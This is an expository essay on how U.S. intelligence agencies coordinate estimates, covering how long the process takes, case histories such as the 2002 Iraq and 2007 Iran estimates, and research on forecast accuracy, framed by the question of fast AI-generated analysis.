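# Interagency Review of Intelligence and the Speed of AI Analysis and Warning

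## What is interagency coordination, and how long does it take?

Interagency coordination is the step in which intelligence offices other than the author's read a draft assessment and agree to it, amend it or record their disagreement. It is one form of review, which means any check on an assessment by a supervisor, another agency, an outside expert or software, before or after release. Release is the moment the assessment reaches people who may act on it. The U.S. intelligence community has eighteen organizations, and nearly all of them may comment on the same draft when the question is among the most serious. Coordinating a major estimate takes from a few weeks to more than a year.

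Leaders do not always have as much time to decide as coordination takes. A decision window is the time between when leaders learn of a threat and when acting on it would no longer help. It may last years for a rival's weapons program and minutes for a missile in flight. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now produce assessments and alerts faster than a person can read them one by one, and an agency that wants to use this output quickly has to decide which of its older checks to keep. One option is standing approval, in which officials approve a method, template or system in advance so that each product it makes needs no separate sign-off. A known hazard is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to flag. How much standing approval or automation bias matters depends on what the older checks consist of and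 how long each part of them takes.

The American system of interagency coordination dates from the Korean War. *Estimative Intelligence* (Ford, 1993), by a former acting chairman of the council that produces the estimates, traces it to two failures in 1950. In a memorandum on 19 June, six days before North Korea invaded the South, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the North's forces could take only limited objectives, including Seoul. The memorandum did not address the North's intentions, over the objections of a few junior analysts who wanted a serious warning of invasion. That autumn, no American intelligence organization clearly warned that China had moved large combat units into North Korea. The system that took shape in the same months was based on the idea that the agencies should pool their evidence, examine it together and give the president a joint judgment that clearly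 showed any disagreement.

### What the agencies write, and for whom

Finished intelligence is analysis written for decision-makers, unlike raw reports and intercepts. The organizations that contribute to it see different parts of the evidence. The CIA runs human sources, and its analysts use every kind of report. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies imagery, and the Defense Intelligence Agency serves the Pentagon and military commanders. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research is far smaller, but Ford thought its officers often knew better than their counterparts what American policy on a question actually was. The armed services, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Energy and Treasury departments have intelligence offices too. The Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created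 in 2004, oversees them all.

The quickest regular product is the President's Daily Brief, a set of short items for the president and the few senior officials the president allows to read it. An item on the day's events usually has to be assigned and finished that day, because the briefers need it before the next morning. Analysts at other agencies have only hours to ask for changes. Items on slower subjects can take days or weeks, but the daily deadline shapes how analysts work. The fast pace also suits the readers. Ford reported that polls of decision-makers repeatedly found that they valued current reporting most and estimates less.

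The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the most formal written judgment of the agencies as a group, is at the slow end of interagency coordination. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior experts under the Director, produces it. According to *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service paper for members of Congress, it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. An estimate covers foreign developments and their likely course. It does not compare American forces with an adversary's, and it seldom considers American plans in detail, partly because the departments that make those plans are reluctant to share them with so many analysts.

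Several shorter forms lie between the two. In *Change and Continuity*, an account of his five years as the council's chairman, Kojm (2015) listed Intelligence Community Assessments, memoranda of a few pages that began as answers to a single official, and the "Sense of the Community" memorandum, which fills both sides of one sheet. By 2014 these made up most of the council's output.

A warning message is meant to make someone act. Strategic warning gives the president, cabinet officers and their staffs notice of a developing threat early enough to change policy or military posture. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or under way, and it must also reach commanders. Neither can wait for the procedure used for estimates, so the agencies have built separate channels for them.

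### An estimate from request to approval

A senior executive branch official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can ask for an estimate, and the council can start one itself. The Director authorizes the work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a background paper from about 2008, and so can decline or redirect a request. Congress ran into this limit when the House tried to require an estimate on climate change by statute. The Bush administration objected that the mandate would set a harmful precedent, and negotiators dropped it after the Director told them that an assessment of the subject was already being prepared. A request takes little labor to make, but it can take up a place in the queue, since the same few experts serve every requester.

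One of the council's National Intelligence Officers, each of whom covers a region or a subject, then writes the terms of reference, which set out the questions the estimate should answer, the drafters and the schedule. The agencies comment on the terms and can press for a different question or scope. In the early 1950s this step provoked long quarrels, because some representatives wanted an encyclopedia of the country concerned and regarded estimating as guesswork. By the end of that decade the agencies sometimes cleared the terms in a few minutes. This step can still take longer when the subject is broad. The council began its estimate of terrorist threats to the United States in October 2006 with a series of roundtables just to settle the terms.

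Drafting is the step that most obviously involves work, and who does it varies. The Council on Foreign Relations described one lead drafter, perhaps from outside government, while the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo for Congress, described several analysts from different agencies. How much new research drafting involves is open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service quoted a 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, which found that the drafters were usually the same analysts whose earlier papers supplied the content, and that they mainly compiled old judgments and debated points of disagreement. If that is right, estimates are slow mostly because people have to argue, and faster drafting would shorten the process only a little. The responsible officer can reject a weak draft, but Ford noted that officers often preferred to have the council's own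 staff repair it rather than send it back to the drafter's home office.

The council's other officers criticize the text before the agencies see it. Robert Hutchings, the council's chairman from 2003 to 2005, made this peer review compulsory after the failure of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The officers now review each estimate twice, once as terms of reference and once as a draft. Kojm called the sessions bracing and said, for example, that the officer for economics brought in investors' views on Russia and Egypt, and that an officer on loan from the National Center for Medical Intelligence made sure drafts on Africa dealt properly with HIV. The reviewers share an employer and a building, so the delay is small for the number of people involved.

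The draft then goes to the agencies, whose experts read it and prepare comments alongside their other duties, so the council spends most of this period waiting. The agencies' representatives then meet to go through the full text line by line. According to the Belfer Center, they also assign the confidence levels at the meeting, in consultation with their home agencies. A representative who dislikes a sentence can argue for different wording and, if that fails, record a dissent, but no agency can simply veto the paper. Ford wrote of the "tyranny" of the draft, which dominated discussion whether or not it was well written. He also observed that the CIA supplied most drafters and that the meetings seldom took place in military offices.

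The agencies that collect the intelligence also check the sources. The CIA's clandestine service, which runs the agency's human sources, examines the reporting behind the text so that analysts do not rely on a source it considers unreliable. This check has been mandatory since the reforms that followed the Iraq estimate. For the terrorism estimate, the FBI and other collecting agencies did the same for their own material. These officers can remove a piece of evidence, and with it a judgment, but they cannot reject the whole estimate. Nobody outside the collecting agency can speed up this step, because only that agency knows who the source is.

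Outside readers join the review late and have the least power over the result. Two experts from outside government read the finished text of the terrorism estimate, and the council highlighted their reactions in the document. The experts could embarrass the agencies but had no power to block the estimate.

The National Intelligence Board, made up of the agency heads and chaired by the Director, approves estimates. In Ford's time its predecessor could approve a text, revise it or send it back, and dissenting chiefs could put their own wording into the body of the paper. The military intelligence chiefs met beforehand to compare their positions. Kojm, who ran the board's meetings for the Director, tried to settle most differences in advance so that the chiefs had only one or two points to resolve, and he twice canceled a meeting because the differences were too wide. The deliberation itself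 takes about a morning, but it has to wait for a date when all the chiefs are free and the disagreements are ready to be settled. The chairman and his deputy could release everything except an estimate on their own authority, so shorter products skip this stage, which probably explains much of the difference in speed.

### From three weeks to seventeen months

When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the Iraq estimate in 2004, it described the agencies' three rough schedules for producing an estimate. As summarized by the Council on Foreign Relations, these were two to three weeks for a fast-track estimate, four to eight weeks for a normal one, and two months or more for a long one. Estimates took about as long in the 1950s and 1960s, when an average one needed six to eight weeks and the large ones on Soviet forces needed six to eight months.

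In a crisis, an estimate could take only hours. On the evening of 5 November 1956, after Moscow had sent Britain and France a threatening note over the Suez crisis, one officer drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour, and the intelligence chiefs, who were already assembling, cleared it around midnight. The process skipped the terms of reference, the agencies' written contributions and the meeting of their representatives, leaving only drafting and approval by the chiefs. An estimate therefore has no fixed duration. The council can skip steps, but it may then miss errors those steps would have caught. The agencies wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate on the fast track, in under three weeks, and its errors persuaded Congress and the agencies that the consequences could be very serious.

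Afterward the schedules grew longer. By 2009, according to the Belfer Center, the process usually took several months and sometimes more than a year. The terrorism estimate is the best documented case because the security consultancy OODA Loop reposted a summary of its history, apparently the official one. The roundtables began in October 2006. A draft went to the agencies in May 2007, the coordination meetings took several days, and the board approved the text on 21 June. The whole process took eight or nine months, about seven of which passed before the other agencies received a draft. The stage known for being slow, in which the agencies review the draft and their representatives meet, took at most seven weeks, including the source checks and the board's approval. This is only one case, but it suggests that managers who want to save time should look first at the scoping and drafting.

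An estimate on Iraq from the same winter missed its deadline. Congress had requested it in August 2006 and wanted it by late December, but in January 2007, with the president about to announce a new Iraq strategy, it was not expected until the end of the month. In KPBS's *Timing of Iraq Intelligence Estimate Questioned*, a National Public Radio story, a spokesman for the Director said the work took half a year because it had to meet the highest analytic standards and involve all sixteen agencies of the day. He denied that politics played a part. Wayne White, a former State Department official who had worked on many estimates, said that pace was normal for less urgent subjects but very unusual for an urgent one. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had written the request, accused intelligence leaders of dragging their feet.

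The officials had a fair answer on one point, since the president's intelligence advisers briefed him every day. Congress had no such briefing and had to respond to the new strategy without the agencies' joint view. Kennedy's other complaint is harder to answer. The previous estimate on Iraq dated from July 2004, and he thought there should have been new ones in 2005 and 2006. A six-month procedure does less harm if it starts six months before the decision, and it was reasonable to expect that for a war already in its fourth year.

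The estimate on Iran's nuclear program took the longest, at seventeen months. Analysts had been working on it for about a year when they received new intelligence in June 2007 and reopened the text. The Belfer Center reported that they brought in an outside group to test an alternative explanation of the new material. They finished the estimate that November, at roughly 140 classified pages. Its most prominent judgment, which the Director made public in early December, was that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. If the agencies had published in the spring, the estimate would probably have lacked that finding or had much less evidence for it. This is the best argument in the record for a slow estimate, although the delay was worthwhile largely because new intelligence arrived.

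Kojm found a way around part of the problem. His officers attended the White House meetings where deputies and cabinet members settled policy, and they passed on an estimate's emerging key judgments whenever a question was ready for decision, without waiting for the board. The officials who most need the answer thus hear a provisional version before the agencies formally agree on the estimate. This requires the officer to be careful about what the agencies have and have not yet accepted.

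### What the reader sees: judgments, dissents and confidence

An estimate opens with its key judgments, a short section that is often the only part senior officials read. When Kojm arrived in 2009, he found that the average estimate had grown from 36 pages in 2006 to 68. In one published estimate on East Asia, he looked for the analysis behind a key judgment and found none, though the text had passed every reviewer. He limited estimates to three pages of key judgments and twenty of supporting analysis, in the same order as the judgments, with further detail in annexes. Denis McDonough, then a senior official at the White House, had told him that the president would read twenty pages on an important subject. Such a limit saves readers time but probably takes writers longer, since they have to agree on what to leave out. Even so, between 2010 and 2014 the council's total production doubled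 while its staff shrank by 6 percent, and the annual number of estimates settled at 50 percent above the 2010 level.

A dissent is a disagreement printed in the assessment under the name of the agency that holds it. People often call it a footnote, although since 2007 the dissenting view has tended to appear in the main text. Dissents matter because an estimate's conclusions are the Director's, and from the beginning the agencies could not outvote him, even when several of them disagreed with him. Without a right to dissent, they would have had to give in or accept a compromise too vague to tell the president anything. After 2004 the law also required the Director to bring differences in analytic judgment to policymakers' attention, and Kojm carried the passage in his pocket to meetings of the board. Dissents preserve candor, and they save time because a chairman can record a disagreement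 without having to resolve it.

A confidence level describes how good the evidence behind a judgment is, which is separate from how likely the event is. An analyst may think a coup unlikely but have only low confidence in that judgment because the reporting is thin. In the Iran estimate, the agencies had "high confidence" that the weapons program had stopped in 2003 and "moderate-to-high confidence" that Tehran was at a minimum keeping the option open. The lower rating meant that the evidence for the second judgment was somewhat weaker, and it should not be read as a probability.

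Intelligence agencies use a standard vocabulary for likelihood because coordination can produce agreement on wording without bringing people's judgments any closer together. In 1951 the agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." When members of the board that produced the estimate compared notes, one had meant odds of about 80 to 20 in favor, another had meant 20 to 80, and the rest were scattered in between, though all of them had approved the sentence. More meeting time does not fix this problem unless the participants first agree on what the words mean.

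The current analytic rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and rewrote in 2014. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. Any careful reader of a draft can check several of the nine, which require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption, consider alternatives, and explain why a judgment has changed since the last report. The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 95 to 99 percent for "almost certain," and it forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

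Under the directive, analysis is timely if it reaches the customer while they can still act on it. The directive also requires rigor and gives no rule for choosing between the two. A late estimate and a careless one both fall short of the standard, so the officer in charge decides how much lateness to risk to avoid carelessness, or the reverse. The directive applies to daily briefing items as well as estimates, so an analyst in a hurry has the same duties as one with a year to spare, but other people have less time to notice a lapse.

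### The British cycle, and who runs the American one now

Britain has a shorter cycle. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the main policy departments, normally meets every week. A small central staff in the Cabinet Office drafts a paper, a group of specialists from the departments reviews it, and the committee then discusses the text and sends it to ministers. These steps correspond to the American drafting, coordination and board stages, and each paper has a fixed target date. The committee usually reports a single agreed view and has no strong tradition of dissenting footnotes. Its papers are far shorter, typically five to seven pages. Kojm considered them as a model but rejected them. He argued that they mixed policy with intelligence and did not try to be comprehensive, and that skeptical cabinet officers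 or members of Congress would not accept a controversial judgment with so few pages behind it. Some of the American delay therefore comes from the need to persuade readers who do not work for the president, which is less of a concern for a British committee serving one cabinet.

In late 2026 the National Intelligence Council and the Director are still central to the American process. In May 2025, however, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy and moved the council from CIA headquarters, where most of its drafters' colleagues work, into her own organization. The detailed public accounts of the steps date from 2015 or earlier, so it is harder to tell from outside how faithfully the council follows each of them under new management. The standards, at least, remain in force as a point of reference. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*,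 published by the National Intelligence University's press in spring 2026, treated Directive 203, whose 2014 rewrite he led, as part of current practice. He also noted that the agencies still judge their products by criteria that date from 1975.

He also gave a reason not to assume that such practices last. By his account, many of the reforms that followed the Iraq failure had first appeared in the early 1970s and then disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them thirty years later.

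## Does coordination make assessments more accurate?

Officials who defend coordination say that reviewers catch errors the drafter missed, such as reliance on a source that another agency distrusts, add evidence that only their own agency holds, and show the president where the agencies disagree. They also say that a department is less likely to disown an assessment once a policy depends on it if the department's own agency had a say in the text. The claims about errors and evidence concern accuracy, so researchers can test them against events. Open disagreement and a common text could be worth some delay even if coordination never improved a forecast.

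### The charge against bargaining

Critics reply that the agencies bargain over wording and that this weakens their judgments. A representative who objects to "probably" may accept "could," and the president then gets a judgment that cannot be proved wrong.

An estimate of the Soviet build-up in Cuba, dated 19 September 1962, shows the harm that vague wording can do. The agencies wrote it a few weeks before American aircraft photographed nuclear missiles there. Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, conceded that the text was labored and inconclusive. He had been deputy head of the Office of National Estimates, the forerunner of the National Intelligence Council. By his account, the agencies discussed at some length whether Moscow would send such missiles but never wrote even that it would "probably" not. Robert Kennedy nevertheless remembered them as advising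 his brother "without reservation" that Cuba would not become a strategic base. Smith thought the drafters had probably meant that the move was unlikely but dangerous enough for the government to prepare for it. He admitted that the text left an "unmistakable impression" that Moscow would probably not send missiles, but the advice to prepare for them did not come through clearly. Smith blamed the drafting, so the case does not prove that bargaining between the agencies made the wording vague.

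Defenders of coordination reasonably answer that a single author can be just as vague, and that nobody will challenge him before release. They also argue that an objection forces the drafter to explain the evidence for a sentence. Competent people who have read the same reports can be expected to agree, they say, so agreement does not prove that anyone gave way, and an agency that cannot accept the text can dissent.

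The right to dissent protects candor only if agencies use it, and for years custom discouraged them from doing so. In *Breaking the ONE*, a history of the estimates on Soviet nuclear forces, Pulcini (2022) found that the Office of National Estimates usually pushed for consensus because it thought this served policymakers best. Disagreements it could not reconcile went into footnotes. In 1968 the agencies judged that the SS-9, a large new Soviet missile, could not carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that it could and asked for a reassessment, but the office confirmed its finding. The answer mattered because a multiple-warhead SS-9 would have strengthened the case for an American missile defense.

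### The dispute over competing analyses

Some officials concluded that the government should commission rival assessments instead of trying to improve a single one. People who draft from last year's estimate tend to inherit its assumptions, and reviewers who helped write it will probably share them. A separate team with the same evidence and different assumptions can show the president how much of a judgment rests on the evidence and how much on inherited assumptions.

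One objection to rival assessments is that whoever picks the rival team largely picks its answer. In 1966 Henry Owen, the State Department's policy planning director, proposed that a group of experts from inside and outside the government reconsider Soviet intentions before the government decided on missile defense. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff dismissed the group as "another Gaither panel," a reference to a 1957 committee that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear capabilities. Rival assessments also leave the president to choose between experts on a question he cannot judge, and he may choose the answer that suits his policy. Pulcini found that many of the policymakers who pressed for changes in the estimates wanted results closer to their policy needs.

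William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the Office of National Estimates in 1973, and the government tried a full competition in 1976. A panel of outsiders, known as Team B, wrote its own analysis of Soviet strategic forces to compare with the agencies' estimate. Its members were hardliners, and most historians have treated the exercise as the Ford administration's concession to opponents of arms control talks. Pulcini placed it in a longer and more respectable argument, dating back to 1960, about how to write estimates. Both readings can be right. Team B is a poor test of competition, because a fair test would have needed people chosen without regard to their views on arms control. It does show that the objection about selection is practical, since the government made that mistake in its first full competition.

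### How the agencies scored themselves

The agencies could have settled part of this argument by tracking how accurate their estimates were, and they began to do so in 1955. When they revised an estimate, each contributing agency criticized the old version, and the estimates office combined the critiques into a "validity study." By 1962 they had completed nearly 150 of these studies and found most of the main judgments valid or substantially correct. But the studies gave no percentages, and the reviewers came from the agencies that had approved the estimates.

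The most useful of them was Smith's own review, in 1958, of more than eighty estimates on the Soviet Union. He listed three truly serious errors, which were failures to foresee the changes in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956, and Moscow's entry into the Middle East in 1955. He attributed the most important errors to resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. Several agencies had reviewed those estimates, evidently without correcting the assumption that it would not.

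By 1969 Smith had given up on tallying how often the estimates were right. He reckoned that those written since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them too easy to be worth counting. Others dealt with contingencies that never arose, and some forecasts might have failed because the government acted on them. He also defended the record with examples, such as the agencies' March 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit by the end of the year, which it did in October. The agencies prepared no coordinated estimate in the months just before the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, although other papers reported the military build-ups. Those two cases are weak evidence on whether coordination improves a text, but they suggest that a slow procedure may produce nothing on the question that turns out to matter.

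Officials tried again in the 1970s, in a program that lasted twenty months, but they mostly measured craft rather than accuracy. Marchio described a division of thirteen people that reviewed 99 daily intelligence items in November 1974 and rated more than half of them "marginal" or "filler." The reviewers also found headlines that the articles did not support, dubious sources and overstatement. In one item, analysts reported an increase in North Korea's helicopters without making clear whether the helicopters were new or the previous count had been too low. A careful colleague can spot such faults before release, but an item without them can still be wrong about the future.

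*Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, a scholarly article written after the Iraq failure, argues that nobody can tell how often estimates are right, because product reviewers grade methods and post-mortems explain notorious errors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has assessed the accuracy of key judgments in its yearly review since about 2013, but the results do not appear to be public. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has compared his agency's scores to fielding percentages in baseball, which are far higher than batting averages, but outsiders cannot check this. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a paper from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, is the closest they have come. It scored ten unclassified products, including the published key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates, and found the forecasts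 reasonably calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Two estimates are too few to support a conclusion about National Intelligence Estimates in general.

Recent work has not filled the gap. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good*, Riehle (2025) was still asking much the same question that Smith had heard from his trainees. As of late 2026, no public study seems to have scored the same drafts before and after coordination, which would show whether coordination improves accuracy.

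### Fifteen hundred Canadian forecasts

The best evidence on the accuracy of working analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports that fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the government's assessment staff between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability, which their managers reviewed. The researchers extracted 3,881 judgments, set aside explanations and conditional forecasts, and asked two outside experts to determine what had happened. This left 1,514 forecasts with both a probability and a clear outcome.

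In 94 percent of these the analysts had been on the right side of even odds. Mandel and Barnes also computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. The score breaks down into three parts:

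0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of events, would have scored 0.240. The analysts improved on that score by 0.182 by distinguishing what would happen from what would not, but lost 0.016 because their probabilities did not quite match how often events happened. Most of that loss came from underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than they predicted and events they called unlikely happened less often.

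The underconfidence was greater on subjects that mattered more to policymakers. This fits the critics' view that review weakens judgments. Mandel and Barnes suggested instead that analysts who must defend their work to skeptical managers learn to be cautious without defaulting to probabilities near 50 percent. Few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent, which supports their explanation. Underconfidence is also easy to correct afterward. By moving each probability to a more extreme point on the analysts' own scale, the researchers cut the average miscalibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. A manager could make that change in minutes if the unit had already measured its own bias.

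Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian results should be compared with other studies. Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were poor and overconfident forecasters, but many of his questions looked five years ahead or more, while 96 percent of the Canadian ones resolved within a year. Over half of the Canadian forecasts earned a nearly perfect score, which suggests the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, later studied 3,622 forecasts, about 2,000 of which they could score, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. Key judgments, which are supposed to address the harder and more important matters, did as well as the rest.

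The Canadian work has a more basic limit as evidence on coordination. One analyst produced each forecast, a manager reviewed it, and other experts and officials commonly commented on the draft. Mandel and Barnes excluded the thirty forecasts that teams had made. Their results show that a small unit with light review can forecast very well up to a year ahead, but not whether coordination among sixteen agencies would have made the forecasts more or less accurate.

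### Coordinated reports against a prediction market

An American study came closer to interagency work by examining a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran on a classified network. Participants used points to trade shares in answers to questions such as whether two armed groups would clash before a certain date, and the price of a share served as the crowd's probability. Thousands of people had joined, and several hundred took part regularly.

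Stastny and Lehner (2018) studied 41 reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, that each gave the consensus judgment of analysts from several agencies. The researchers turned passages from the reports into 99 questions and posted them on the prediction market. Because the reports seldom used numbers, the researchers asked five experienced analysts to read them and state the probabilities they implied, though not every analyst read every report. They then compared these probabilities with the market price on the same day.

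The market's average error was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. The traders had fresher news because their questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out, but that does not seem to explain the whole gap. When readers adjusted the reports' judgments for events since publication, the error fell only to 0.394, and the market's lead was smaller where the delay was longer. Both methods exaggerated the likelihood of events. Of 24 estimates in which readers took a report to imply roughly a 70 percent chance, the event happened in eight.

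The result is weaker evidence against coordination than it appears, because part of the error attributed to the reports probably came from the difficulty of extracting a number from prose. A critic who reanalyzed the data in the same journal found that the five readers' figures for the reports had a correlation of 0.52 with their own forecasts, which they had made alone just before opening each report. Those forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Traders could also choose their questions and revise their forecasts whenever they liked, which the reports' drafters could not.

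I would put more weight on a simpler finding in the same data. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people had answered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more, even though they were experienced analysts reading texts that several agencies had agreed to. Some of the spread arose because the questions were often narrower than the passages behind them. Even so, this is the best available measurement of the problem critics describe, that agreed wording can hide what the agencies actually agreed on.

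The study compares two ways of pooling opinion and has no uncoordinated reports as a baseline, so it cannot show whether coordination made the reports better or worse than their first drafts. On 139 questions, Goldstein and colleagues found that pooled forecasts from volunteers in a public tournament were more accurate than the market, with an average daily Brier score of 0.15 against 0.23. Oliver, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these volunteers were a much broader group than the elite "superforecasters" who are often credited with beating intelligence officers in this comparison. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) regarded crowd forecasts as a complement to ordinary analysis, not a replacement, but found it puzzling that the agencies made negligible use of crowd forecasting platforms in their reporting.

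### Why more reviewers help less than expected

Some simple mathematics explains why a long list of reviewing agencies can reassure readers more than it should. Suppose that n agencies each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of missiles a country will have in five years. Each agency's error has variance s², meaning that its squared error averages s². Let r be the correlation between any two agencies' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same one. The average of the n estimates then has variance

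s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Squaring the sum of the n errors gives n terms that average s² and n(n − 1) cross terms that average rs². Dividing by n² gives the formula. Adding agencies shrinks only the part that contains n, so the variance never falls below rs².

With sixteen agencies and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.53s², compared with 0.06s² if their errors were independent. Two independent agencies would do slightly better than the sixteen, at 0.50s². Four agencies with a correlation of 0.5 already reach 0.63s², so adding more helps little. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 would help more, reducing the variance for four agencies to 0.48s².

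The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured the correlation for intelligence agencies. It is likely to be high, because the agencies read many of the same intercepts and reports from human sources, and they comment on a single draft, which tends to set the terms of the discussion. The errors Smith found in the Soviet estimates look like the kind that reviewers share.

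The formula understates the value of coordination, however, because coordination is more than averaging. An agency that knows a source has lied can remove the resulting error entirely, which averaging cannot do. A reviewer's value therefore depends mostly on whether he has seen something the drafter has not. An officer in a hurry would do better to consult two agencies with separate sources than ten that rely on the same reporting.

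Experiments with volunteers support both pooling and discussion. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), co-written by Tetlock, describes a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Those who shared information and discussed their reasons in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone, by about 10 percent according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. Discussion probably made team members' errors more alike, but the benefit of learning from one another was greater. The volunteers had no agency to defend and no joint text to negotiate, so the result supports exchanging evidence more than it supports meeting to negotiate a text line by line.

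There is also evidence for collecting opinions before people confer. *Are markets more accurate than polls* describes an experiment in which participants had to state their own probability each time they traded. An algorithm that combined these stated beliefs was at least as accurate as the market price, and combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. The agencies could do something similar with little effort by asking each reviewer for a probability before sending out the draft.

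### What accuracy scores leave out

A Brier score penalizes a false alarm and a missed disaster equally. Tetlock and Mellers observed that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III could expect no public acclaim. Some practitioners go further and call accuracy the wrong standard, because an analyst who waits to be confident before warning may leave policymakers no time to prepare. Their argument has merit for warnings, but it is a weak reason not to score the many ordinary forecasts that the agencies make every year.

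Explanations also have value that forecast scores don't measure. In Stastny and Lehner's data, there were 37 cases in which readers moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one they thought a report implied, and the new forecast was more accurate in 32 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers learned something from the analysis, which a market price does not include, even where they rejected its conclusion.

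A common text also lets the State Department and the Pentagon argue about policy without first arguing about the facts, and it makes it harder for an official to pick whichever agency's view is most convenient. Nobody has quantified these benefits, and they depend on real agreement among the agencies. But an error that every agency approved may take longer to correct than one made by a single office, because each agency must explain its approval before it can abandon the judgment.

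## What was lost when the 2002 Iraq estimate was written in three weeks?

The best-known error that nearly every American intelligence agency approved is the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no significant stockpiles, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear program after 1991. The main evidence on whether the estimate's fast schedule was to blame comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), which discusses the schedule in its eleventh section, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*.

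### Nineteen days

The agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, and their last full joint assessment of them was in December 2000. On 9 September 2002, with Congress debating military action, Senator Richard Durbin asked George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, for an estimate and a public summary. Bob Graham, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote the next day and also asked about Iraq's armed forces, the effects of an American attack on its neighbors and how Saddam Hussein was likely to respond. Dianne Feinstein wrote to the president on 13 September, and Carl Levin wrote to Tenet on 17 September. When Richard Lugar said at a hearing that day that the president had no estimate on Iraq, Tenet answered that estimates of the worldwide missile threat had covered Iraq's weapons and that he saw the president six mornings a week.

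By then the work had begun. Tenet had ordered the estimate by 12 September, and in his memoir, as quoted on the website 911plus, he called it a "crash project" that he had agreed to reluctantly. He limited it to Iraq's weapons, a narrower subject than Graham had requested. It was due on 1 October, but it is unclear who set that date. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told the committee's staff that the CIA's congressional office had agreed on the date with the committee, but neither could produce a record of it.

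Four of the council's officers divided the work. One managed the estimate and handled the nuclear and missile parts, a second took chemical weapons and drones, a third took biological weapons, and the fourth helped with regional questions. To save time, they began by copying language from existing papers. The agencies received a draft on 23 September. Their analysts met for one day, 25 September, although one participant later remembered two days. A second draft went out on 26 September. The board of agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October, and the council printed it the same day.

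The council skipped its peer review and its review by outside experts. The vice chairman said that four officers working together amounted to a "virtual peer review" and that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus." He may have been right about most outsiders, but the Air Force, the Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research each disagreed with part of the estimate, so other views were not hard to find.

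### What the analysts said they missed

The most damaging gap was between the key judgments and the text behind them. The key judgments stated flatly that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons." Two CIA analysts, one for each kind of weapon, told the committee's staff that "we assess" or "we judge" would have been more accurate, since the claim was an inference. The chemical weapons analyst also objected to the judgment that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry "primarily" to support weapons. She thought the weapons program had benefited from the rebuilding but was not the reason for it. A State Department analyst said the agencies had failed to coordinate the key judgments adequately.

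The same mismatch confused the reviewers. According to the key judgments, Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents." In the section on biological weapons, the drafters conceded they had no information linking the current drones to that purpose. The Air Force dissented, arguing that the drones' small size suggested they were for reconnaissance. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts agreed with the Air Force but saw no need for a footnote, because the body of the estimate did not make the claim the Air Force disputed.

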